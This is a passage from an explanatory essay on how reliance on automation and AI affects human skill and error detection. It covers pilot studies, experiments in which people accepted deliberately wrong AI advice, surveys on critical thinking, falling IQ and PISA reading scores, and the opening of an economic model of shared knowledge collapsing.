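Airlines have worried about this problem for much longer than hospitals. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

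The pilots could still fly by hand. When they flew an arrival with both systems off, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble with what Casner, speaking to Inside Science, called "flat-out intellectual work," such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or deciding which navigational step came next.

Casner and colleagues also tested whether pilots noticed instrument failures. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that warns of such failures, then made the pilot's own compass display or altimeter wrong while others in the cockpit stayed right. The pilot had to spot the odd reading and confirm it against the other instruments. Recognising failures was one of the skills in which the researchers saw more frequent and more serious problems.

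Attention may be part of the reason. When the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with the autopilot and flight director off. Performance on the mental tasks was linked to how much pilots' minds wandered while they used automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the machine. But they tested each pilot in a single day and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

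Finding a polyp is more like noticing a faulty altimeter than like steering a plane. If doctors resemble pilots, they will probably keep their skill at handling the colonoscope but lose some of their skill at spotting polyps. A test of how well they handle the colonoscope would miss this more important loss.

### Scheduled practice

Aviation regulators had rules about practice before they worried about automation. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who have been inactive for six months may no longer fly on instruments alone, which is mentally demanding. But they can be inactive for almost two years and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers.

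*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand. By 2017, when it published *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, the FAA had added manual exercises to airlines' mandatory training, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, it only recommended that airlines encourage hand-flying when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The European regulator, EASA (2013), also recommended practice in simulators and on ordinary flights, and noted that its advice was not mandatory.

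In a similar proposal for medicine, Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation, and to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors who hand over part of the search to AI may be able to focus on more useful tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails.

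The European guidance by Mori and colleagues says doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy before using AI, and hospitals should monitor detection rates before, during and after its introduction. It suggests that hospitals could withdraw the AI if results get worse. These are good-practice statements, not rules, and none calls for regular sessions without AI.

Practising without AI is also harder to justify on a patient than in a flight simulator. Patients of experienced doctors may lose little, since AI seems to add little to what those doctors find. Junior doctors have the most to learn from working unaided, but their patients would also lose the most from it.

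Doctors in the Polish study worked without AI almost half the time, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice alone did not prevent it, and keeping doctors alert may matter more than giving them more unaided examinations.

Monitoring would reveal a large loss of skill, but only if it pooled results from many doctors. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before it introduced AI, and as many from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 each after, so a centre could not have told which of them had got worse.

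## People given wrong advice by AI

Researchers can test whether people catch errors by giving them wrong answers and counting how many people accept them, as some did with rigged calculators. This avoids a problem with studying hospitals, which rarely know which polyps their doctors missed. In recent experiments with AI advice, people accepted most of the wrong answers and became more confident. But the AI was wrong far more often than a typical chatbot, so it is harder to say whether people were foolish to trust it.

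### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The study included five experiments with 3,132 people. News outlets reported these findings in July 2026, and Constantin (2026) gave all three pairs of figures in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

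All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong. The researchers had chosen the questions because they expected the model to get them wrong. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a model trained mostly on text tends to make them up. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier.

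| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live AI | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 2. Saved wrong answers | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 3. People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3. Same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4. No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
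| 4. Same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5. Advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5. Same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The headline fall in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, comes from the second experiment, while the accuracy figures pool the last three and the confidence figures come from the third. In the third experiment, "I don't know" answers fell only from 17% to 1%, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess. But the fall was large in every experiment, including the one where advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in search results.

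People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers. When no money was at stake, it replaced about two-thirds of the correct answers. Many of these were probably guesses, since the researchers accepted "a car" as the vehicle one character drives, and green, brown or blue as the colour of a turtle. Someone who replaces a guess with the AI's answer doesn't give up much knowledge.

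People may have had good reason to rely on the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know it was wrong, and if chatbots had usually given them good answers, they had some reason to prefer this one's answer to none. Their average confidence of 76% would have been about right for an AI that is correct three times in four. Without AI, people's average confidence of 30% was close to the 28% of questions they got right. So they had a fair idea of how little they knew about these films, but overestimated the AI.

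Newer models did better. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got the question about the vehicle wrong but were often right on the others, so someone who trusted them would have learned more than someone who answered "I don't know". In everyday use, most AI advice is right, so accepting it usually helps. It does harm when the advice is wrong, because a person who would once have admitted ignorance now confidently repeats the mistake. The experiments didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

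In the formula for errors that get through, *e* was close to 100%, and the results reflect *c* and *d* together. For someone who had not seen the film and did not look it up, *d* was close to zero. The formula treats every unchecked answer as accepted, but people who can't check an answer can still decline to believe it, and AI advice made them much less likely to do so.

Having money at stake helped a little. People in some groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and got more answers right. But most still trusted the AI too much. Under the payment rule in the third experiment, people without AI would have lost an average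 of about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with it about 38 cents.

### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested an assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, rather than using it to support one's own reasoning. Their three experiments, plus a small online sample, had 1,372 participants.

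People answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. An assistant based on GPT-4o was available on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

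| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table also includes questions on which people didn't consult it. Assuming that access to the assistant didn't affect accuracy on those questions, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people did consult it. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

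Across all the experiments, people who asked the AI and got a wrong answer gave that answer 73% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 7% of the time. So they rejected about 27% of the errors, which is a direct estimate of *c × d*. The experiments can't show whether people accepted the other errors because they didn't check or because their checks failed.

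Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone surrendered their judgement, because they might have made the same mistake without AI. People without AI got more than half of the questions wrong in the first experiment, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answers as the assistant. Comparing people who received wrong advice with people who had no AI is better evidence, because it counts only the extra mistakes. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in that experiment.

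On the same figures, access to the assistant raises average accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it the same way, they would get 69% of the questions right, compared with 46% without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

### Who resisted, and what helped

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three-quarters lower for each standard deviation increase in score. People who enjoyed effortful thinking used the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. These results fit Bainbridge's view that people need skill of their own to supervise a machine.

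Trust seemed to have the opposite effect. One standard deviation more trust in AI went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so those who caught the assistant making mistakes may have trusted it less as a result.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question, which made it harder to reason with or without AI. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 20% to 12% on questions where the assistant was wrong. On questions where it was right, those under the limit still answered 71% correctly, compared with 33% for people under time pressure without AI.

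In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

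However, the unaided accuracy of people who had rewards and feedback rose even more. Wrong advice left them 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for people who had neither. An AI has to be more accurate to help people who reason better alone. On these figures, the assistant would have to be right about 53% of the time to help people who had rewards and feedback, but only 31% of the time to help people who had neither. All these figures are rough, because each person in this experiment answered only one question without AI.

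Even with feedback, people accepted 58% of the wrong answers they got from the assistant. This is harder to excuse than trusting an AI about an unfamiliar film, since they had a chance to learn that the assistant was unreliable, though seven questions gave them little time to do so. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. If most of it came from the feedback, it may not carry over to everyday use, where someone who accepts a wrong summary of a contract may not find out for years.

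### Better scores and inflated estimates

Correct advice can also make people overrate their results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But the ChatGPT users thought, on average, that they had solved 16.5.

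One reason seems to be that they overrated the AI. They estimated that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, when it averaged 13.65. Using it on all 20 did not correct this impression, as their estimate before starting had been lower, at 16.5.

Some of the overestimate may be ordinary overconfidence. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than people in the earlier study solved. The second study of 452 participants, about half of whom worked without AI, found the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

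The university also reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. That suggests a low *c*, although users could have checked answers in their heads. People's confidence was little help in deciding what to check. In the first study, they were 82% confident on average when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the correct one would have the higher confidence only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

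*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests a more general reason for misjudgements like these. Before AI, a beginner's essay usually looked like a beginner's, so the writer could learn something about their own ability from it. With AI, a beginner can produce an essay that looks like an expert's.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21, though people who overrate their scores may also overrate their understanding of AI. Two other parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical application, had no detectable link with overestimation.

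Overconfidence about work done with AI may not carry over to work done without it. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people underestimated their scores on the final unaided test by an average of half a question to one question out of six, whether or not they had practised with AI. Access to the assistant made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their predictions. People may misjudge work they did with AI more than they misjudge their own ability. However, searching online for explanations made people overrate what they could explain themselves.

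### What the surveys add

Surveys cover real work and study, but the three best-known ones show only correlations between some habits and attitudes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in AI applied less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills applied more. This critical thinking included verifying the output, so the survey is mainly about *c*, as workers remembered it.

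Trust may reduce checking, but a lack of checking may also sustain trust, because workers who rarely check will rarely find a mistake. The kind of task could also explain both. A worker who trusts AI to fix grammar but not to interpret a contract may check the contract work more, which would be good judgement.

Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people linked heavier AI use to lower critical thinking scores, but people who already disliked thinking hard may have been quicker to adopt AI. The survey also did not give people an AI's answers and count the errors they caught, so it did not measure *c* or *d* directly.

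*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. In the survey's statistical model, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection and 0.41 less critical thinking. These habits could affect whether students check AI's answers and how well they check them, but the survey didn't measure either.

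Students who were more confident with computers used AI more and reported less critical thinking. This need not contradict the survey of workers, because Lee and colleagues asked about confidence in doing the task itself. A student can be good with software and still know too little chemistry to question a chatbot's answer. Previous experience with AI made no detectable difference to the pattern among students, so it may not fade as they gain experience.

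All three surveys also rely on people's descriptions of their own thinking. The ChatGPT users who took the logic test misjudged their scores by three and a half questions out of 20, and they may be no better at judging how carefully they think. Heavy AI users might also report less critical thinking because AI made the work feel easier, even if they still checked the parts that mattered. Choudhuri and colleagues used established questionnaires and found no sign that the survey format itself had created the links, but this doesn't show that students described their habits accurately. A study that followed the same people for several years and planted occasional errors in the AI's answers would provide much better evidence.

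### When is it reasonable to check less?

Checking is worth the trouble if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost:

*e* × *d* × harm from accepting an error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and checking an answer takes five minutes and catches half of the errors. Each check then has a 1% chance of catching an error, so it saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. People can reasonably skip the check for a film recommendation, but probably not for a tax return. As AI gets better, it makes sense to check fewer of its answers.

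People who lose the skill to find errors also have less reason to check for them. If the user could find 80% of errors instead of half, the same check would be worthwhile for any mistake that wasted more than about five hours. Checking less often may then weaken the skill further.

This reasoning fails when people misjudge *e*. The people who took the logic test thought ChatGPT was wrong about 11% of the time. At that rate, a five-minute check that finds half of the errors would be worth doing only if a mistake would waste more than about 90 minutes. At the true rate of 32%, the check would be worth doing for any mistake that would waste more than about half an hour.

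An AI's high average accuracy can also mislead people about how well it answers a particular kind of question. An AI that is excellent at logic may lack information about the ship in an *Asterix* film, and users can't tell this from a fluent answer. Without some idea of which questions the AI gets wrong, they will trust it on its weak subjects because it does well on its strong ones.

Checking AI's answers less can also be reasonable for the user but bad for other people. An office worker who skips a five-minute check saves that time, but a customer may suffer from a mistake the check would have caught. A worker who considers only their own time will check too little, even if they know exactly how often the AI is wrong.

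People can estimate an AI's error rate by checking a random sample of its answers. If they thoroughly check 60 answers to similar questions and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 5%. If their checks catch only half of the errors, the same result means the rate is probably below about 10%. To be equally sure that serious mistakes occur in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, they would have to check about 3,000 answers thoroughly and find no serious mistakes, which few people would do for a tool they use to save time.

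## Falling test scores and the reversed Flynn effect

In many rich countries, scores on reading and reasoning tests were falling before people had chatbots, so AI can't have started these declines. Norwegian men's average score on the army's intelligence test peaked with those born in 1975, and 15-year-olds' reading scores have been dropping since about 2012. The declines show how fast a whole population's unaided skills can change, and the scores show how well people could read and reason when they began handing that work to AI.

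### The Flynn effect and its reversal

An IQ score compares a person with other people who took the same test. Test makers set the average at 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. During the twentieth century, people kept doing better on the same questions, so the standard for an average score kept rising. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that found gains of about three points a decade. At that rate, an average person in 2000 would have scored about 115 by the standards of 1950, higher than roughly 84% of people in 1950.

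The rise then stopped or reversed in some countries. The Danish study cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes gains in Finland until 1997 and in Norway until the mid-1990s, followed by declines in both.

Some researchers suspected that scores were falling because the population had changed. People with lower scores might be having more children and passing on genes for lower ability, or immigrants might be doing worse on tests designed for people who had grown up in the country. Either could lower the average even if nobody's upbringing or schooling had got worse.

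### Comparing brothers

Norway used to test nearly all its young men for military service, so researchers could use the results to check these explanations. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed more than 730,000 results from men born between 1962 and 1991. According to the magazine Reason, the average score was 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.4 for those born in 1989. Scores therefore fell by about two points a decade between the 1975 and 1989 birth years. Some headlines reported a fall of seven points per generation, which is what that rate would add up to over thirty-odd years.

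Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers. Full brothers have the same parents, so the younger doesn't inherit worse genes on average, and both share the family's migration history. If the national average had fallen only because different kinds of families were having sons, younger brothers would have scored no worse relative to older ones than before.

But scores did fall within families, according to *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019). Later-born sons usually score slightly below their older brothers, so Bratsberg and Rogeberg first adjusted for birth order. After that adjustment, scores within families rose up to the men born around 1975 and then fell, as the national average had.

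In this first calculation, the fall within families was substantially smaller than the fall between them, so changes in the population could have explained the rest. The researchers then looked at families whose first two children were boys and made further adjustments. One adjustment accounted for men with missing scores, who were more common towards the end of the period and tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than it looked. After these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched completely. The exact match depends on the adjustments, but both calculations found a decline among brothers.

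This is strong evidence that neither immigration nor inherited differences between families caused the fall. Something in Norwegian life changed and affected younger brothers more than older ones, but the study doesn't identify what it was. Schools, reading habits and entertainment are possible causes. Smartphones, which many people blame for more recent declines, can't explain much of this fall, because the youngest men in the study took the test in about 2009, before most people had one.

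### Worse skills or an outdated test

Scores can also fall because a test is out of date. If a vocabulary test contains words that people no longer use, each new generation will do worse on it even if their vocabulary is no smaller. The Nordic review reports that Norwegian scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary, and cites a study that attributed the falls partly to outdated words and partly to people relying on digital tools for calculation. It also cites a more recent Norwegian study, which suggests that the changes in scores have more to do with the tests and with people specialising in different skills than with intelligence.

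"People just practise different things now" may be a good reply to the fear that intelligence is declining, but it doesn't show that people can still check the machines that took over the work. A young man loses nothing useful if he doesn't recognise an obsolete word. But if he is slow at arithmetic because his phone does it for him, he has less unaided skill than his father, though he may be just as intelligent, and he would probably be less likely to notice that a calculator was wrong.

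Researchers can check whether a test question has become outdated by seeing whether people of the same overall ability answer it correctly less often than in earlier years. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* used a test that passed this kind of check and still found that German students had become worse at reasoning about shapes and patterns, so an outdated test can't easily explain the decline. However, the study covers one country, a narrow age range and a single type of reasoning.

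Average scores can also hide changes in how strongly different abilities are related. People who are good at one kind of mental test have usually been good at others too, but *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that this link weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018, even as scores rose. The samples were fairly small, with 630 people in 2005 and 286 in 2018. If people are becoming more specialised, they will probably be good at catching an AI's errors in their own field but less reliable outside it, where they are also more likely to ask for its help.

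American scores moved in different directions as well. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) studied scores from 2006 to 2018. People tested later did worse on verbal reasoning, completing visual patterns, and series of letters and numbers, but better at mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. If they had simply been less willing to concentrate on an online test, they would probably have done worse at rotating shapes too.

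However, the participants were volunteers who had found the test online, and the kind of people taking it may have changed by 2018. The Norwegian study avoids this problem because the army tested almost everyone. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* recounts that Dworak and colleagues also caution that a generation with higher scores isn't necessarily smarter in practice. By the same reasoning, falling scores don't necessarily mean that people are becoming less intelligent.

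Some of the falls in test scores seem to be real losses of particular skills, but the evidence for a decline in general intelligence is weak. Particular skills matter more than general intelligence for judging AI. For example, someone checking whether a chatbot has misrepresented a report has to be able to read the report.

### What happened to reading

The best evidence on reading comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests whether 15-year-olds can apply what they know to realistic problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026. Average scores in OECD countries were the lowest so far in all three main subjects.

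| Subject | Change, 2015 to 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | −14 points |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 |
| Science | −7 | −3 (could be chance) |

Students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the fall in reading is equivalent to nearly a year and a half of schooling. This conversion is rough because the yearly gain varies by country. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates the gain in reading at about 11 points in Serbia and 24 in England. The fall began before 2015. Thomas (2026), in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, reports that the average peaked at 501 in 2012 and had dropped to 466 by 2025.

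Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell most on questions about longer texts and on questions that asked them to evaluate what they had read or combine information from several places. The rates fell least on questions that only required finding a single fact. A chatbot can find a fact for a student, but the student would have to read and compare two articles to notice that the chatbot's summary had mixed up their conclusions.

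Students are also rushing more. "Hasty reading", the OECD's term for reading quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9% of cases. The test opens with simple statements that measure reading speed and accuracy, and the share of students who gave fast, wrong answers to these rose from almost 7% to 11%. Students also reached more of the questions at the end of the test, so they seem to be guessing quickly at questions they would once have run out of time for.

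Since PISA doesn't count towards anyone's grades, some students may have stopped trying. Students did report putting in less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found few other signs of this. In most countries, the decline was at least as steep among students who took the reading test first, when they were fresh. Students also answered the background questionnaire with slightly more care than before. Fewer gave the same answer to every statement in a set that included both "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school".

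Even if lack of effort explains part of the fall in scores, students who don't bother to check a text will accept the same errors as students who lack the skill to find them.

Adults' reading scores haven't always fallen along with teenagers'. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 2022 and 2023, and found that literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark. In most other countries it had stagnated or declined. Yet between 2015 and 2025, reading scores among 15-year-olds fell at a rate of 55 points per decade in Finland and 39 in Denmark. Whatever harmed teenagers' reading there evidently did not do the same to adults, who had learned to read earlier, like the older drivers who had learned to find their way before GPS.

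### Checking sources and trusting common sense

The 2025 study also asked students how they decide what to believe. Across OECD countries, 46% both supported checking sources and trusted scientific evidence over common sense. Another 37% supported checking sources but put common sense first, 11% trusted science but didn't support checking, and 5% did neither. The OECD concludes that more than half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation.

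However, these figures describe attitudes. *PISA 2025*, a commentary by the OECD's education director (Schleicher, 2026), gives the statement students responded to, which is that information from one source "should be checked" against other reliable sources. That is easy to agree with, and 83% of students did, but their agreement doesn't show how many of them check anything or would recognise a reliable source.

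Preferring common sense can also help students catch errors. In one case, students doubted a rigged calculator when it gave an unlikely age for their grandmother. But Schleicher worries that students who rely on common sense will accept a plausible answer from a chatbot without examining the evidence, and on a question about vaccines they may well do so. A student who trusts common sense over science may be good at catching absurd errors but poor at catching plausible ones.

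Only about 7% of students in OECD countries score at the highest levels in science, where students can use sophisticated fact-checking to judge whether information is trustworthy. In 2025, 20% were low performers in reading, mathematics and science, up from 16% in 2022, according to an OECD press release. These students can have trouble understanding even simple texts. A chatbot that explains things in plain language could help them a lot, but they would also struggle to notice when its explanation is wrong.

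### Students who use chatbots

By 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, and only 14% never or almost never used them for schoolwork. In PISA's science test, students who didn't use AI for particular tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment, scored about 20 points higher on average than those who did. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* reports the widest gap, which was for drafting assignments. After adjustment for family background, students who never or almost never used AI for this averaged 509, and those who did so almost every day averaged 481.

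A gap of 28 points is more than a year of schooling, but the pattern of scores suggests that much of it comes from which students use AI rather than from AI's effect on them. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that for summarising texts and researching topics, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used it twice a year or less. Asking a chatbot for one or two summaries in a year can't have set a student back much, so if such students score below both non-users and regular users, the reason is almost certainly something else about them.

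Daily users also scored lower than moderate users. Heavy use may have lowered their scores, or struggling students may turn to a chatbot more often. PISA can't separate these explanations, because it asked students about their AI use and tested them at the same time.

The direction of the gap varies by country. In Canada and New Zealand, students who regularly used AI to draft assignments scored 29 and 36 points lower than others, but in Thailand and Macao they scored 24 and 21 points higher. Teachers in Thailand and Macao may make better use of AI, but a simpler explanation is that stronger students there adopted it first.

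Why students use AI seems to matter too. Students who used a chatbot about once a week "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users of the same family background. Those who used it for this purpose almost every day, or only occasionally, did worse. This fits the trials in which students lost more when AI did their exercises than when it explained things. But "to help me learn" is vague enough that a student who copies answers could sincerely choose it.

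Among students who used AI every day, those whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher in science. Schleicher and the OECD both recommend more of these lessons, but the gap may not mean that they protect heavy users, because students from better-off families were more likely to get them. After accounting for the background of students and their schools, the OECD found no link, on average across all students, between assessing AI's output in class and science scores. It still found a positive link for lessons on assessing information found online.

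The lessons may still be worthwhile. A class that practises finding errors in chatbot answers might get better at it without learning any more physics, and a science test wouldn't show that improvement. To find out, researchers would have to teach some randomly chosen classes to assess AI's output and then test how well every class finds errors in a set of answers.

### How much of the fall could AI explain?

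ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so chatbots had almost no chance to affect results up to that year's test. By then reading scores had been falling for about a decade. The sharpest losses in evaluating information also came early, between 2018 and 2022, when they stood out from losses on other types of question. Over the whole period to 2025, the decline was more even across question types. If chatbots were the main reason that students stopped thinking critically about texts, we would expect the losses in evaluating information to stand out more after 2022.

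Schleicher reports that falls in scores between the 2016 and 2021 rounds of PIRLS, an international reading test taken mostly by nine- and ten-year-olds, foreshadowed most of the later falls among 15-year-olds. Both rounds took place before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused the part of the decline that was already visible in primary school.

But AI may have made things worse since then. Reading scores fell by about 11 points from 2018 to 2022, or under three points a year. They fell by another 14 over the next three years, or nearly five points a year, while chatbots spread through schools.

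The results by family background are also consistent with AI lowering scores. Students who use AI often tend to come from better-off families, so any harm from AI would probably show up among them first. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged students and by only 4 among the most disadvantaged. Schleicher puts the gap between the two groups at 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Together, these figures imply a gap of about 93 points in 2022, so it widened before chatbots arrived and narrowed sharply afterwards.

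This evidence is suggestive at best, because advantaged students may also have read more for pleasure to begin with, and their reading scores may have fallen more as that habit faded. Science scores are harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI. A chatbot can do science homework as easily as reading homework, but average science scores did not change significantly after 2022. They rose by 12 points in the United Kingdom and by 18 in Türkiye.

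The other obvious explanations don't fit neatly either. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading scores still fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks that spring and saw no significant change, so the pandemic closures that many people blame don't fully explain the pattern. Students in 2025 reported spending slightly less of their leisure time on digital devices outside school than students had in 2022, which doesn't fit the surge in screen time given as the cause in Thomas's headline. They also reported spending more of their leisure time on social networks, so what they do on screens may matter more than the total.

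The OECD thinks many smaller changes are together lowering scores, including less reading of long texts, more missed school, more disruption in class and weaker motivation. Reading scores also tended to fall more in countries where fewer students described themselves as curious about many things. The OECD's explanation is plausible but would be hard to disprove. A student who has lost interest in reading might also be less curious and quicker to hand an assignment to a chatbot.

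We should therefore be cautious about blaming AI for the next fall in scores. Reading scores were already falling by almost three points a year, so they could drop another ten points by the end of the decade without any effect from AI. Stable scores wouldn't show that AI was harmless either, because better teaching or phone bans might be offsetting any damage. Comparing countries that introduced AI into schools at different times would help, though they will differ in other ways too.

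The declines also don't show that further losses are inevitable. The Flynn effect suggests that changes in how people live and learn can raise scores across a whole population for decades. Türkiye's reading scores rose 34 points per decade between 2015 and 2025, while the OECD average fell. If AI weakens reading, schools can probably help counter the effect.

Researchers may not find out in time, though. Norwegian IQ scores started to fall among men tested in the mid-1990s. It took researchers more than 20 years to show that the cause was environmental, and they still disagree about what it was. Tests like PISA are also given only every few years and measure error detection indirectly, through questions about evaluating texts. Regularly including some wrong answers written by a chatbot, and counting how many students catch them, could track the ability to judge AI itself, even if nobody could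 yet explain the trend.

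## An economic model in which shared knowledge shrinks

Trials that compare AI users with non-users can't show what happens when nearly everyone uses AI. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a public forum may lose nothing, but the next programmer with the same problem won't find the answer on the forum. If enough people do this, everyone who searches the forum will find fewer answers there, including those who never use AI.

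In an economic model from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), accurate AI helps each person who uses it but shrinks the knowledge they all share, in some conditions to nothing. The work is pure theory, so it can show how such a loss could happen but not how likely it is.

### How the model works

In each period a new group of people arrives, and everyone has to answer two questions. One is general, such as how a disease works, and has the same answer for everybody. The other is personal, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. The personal answer is useless without the general one. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease they don't understand.

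The model follows three quantities:

- *X* is shared knowledge, or how precisely the community knows the general answer.
- *e* is the effort a person puts into their own question.
- *τ* (tau) is the accuracy of the AI's advice on that question.

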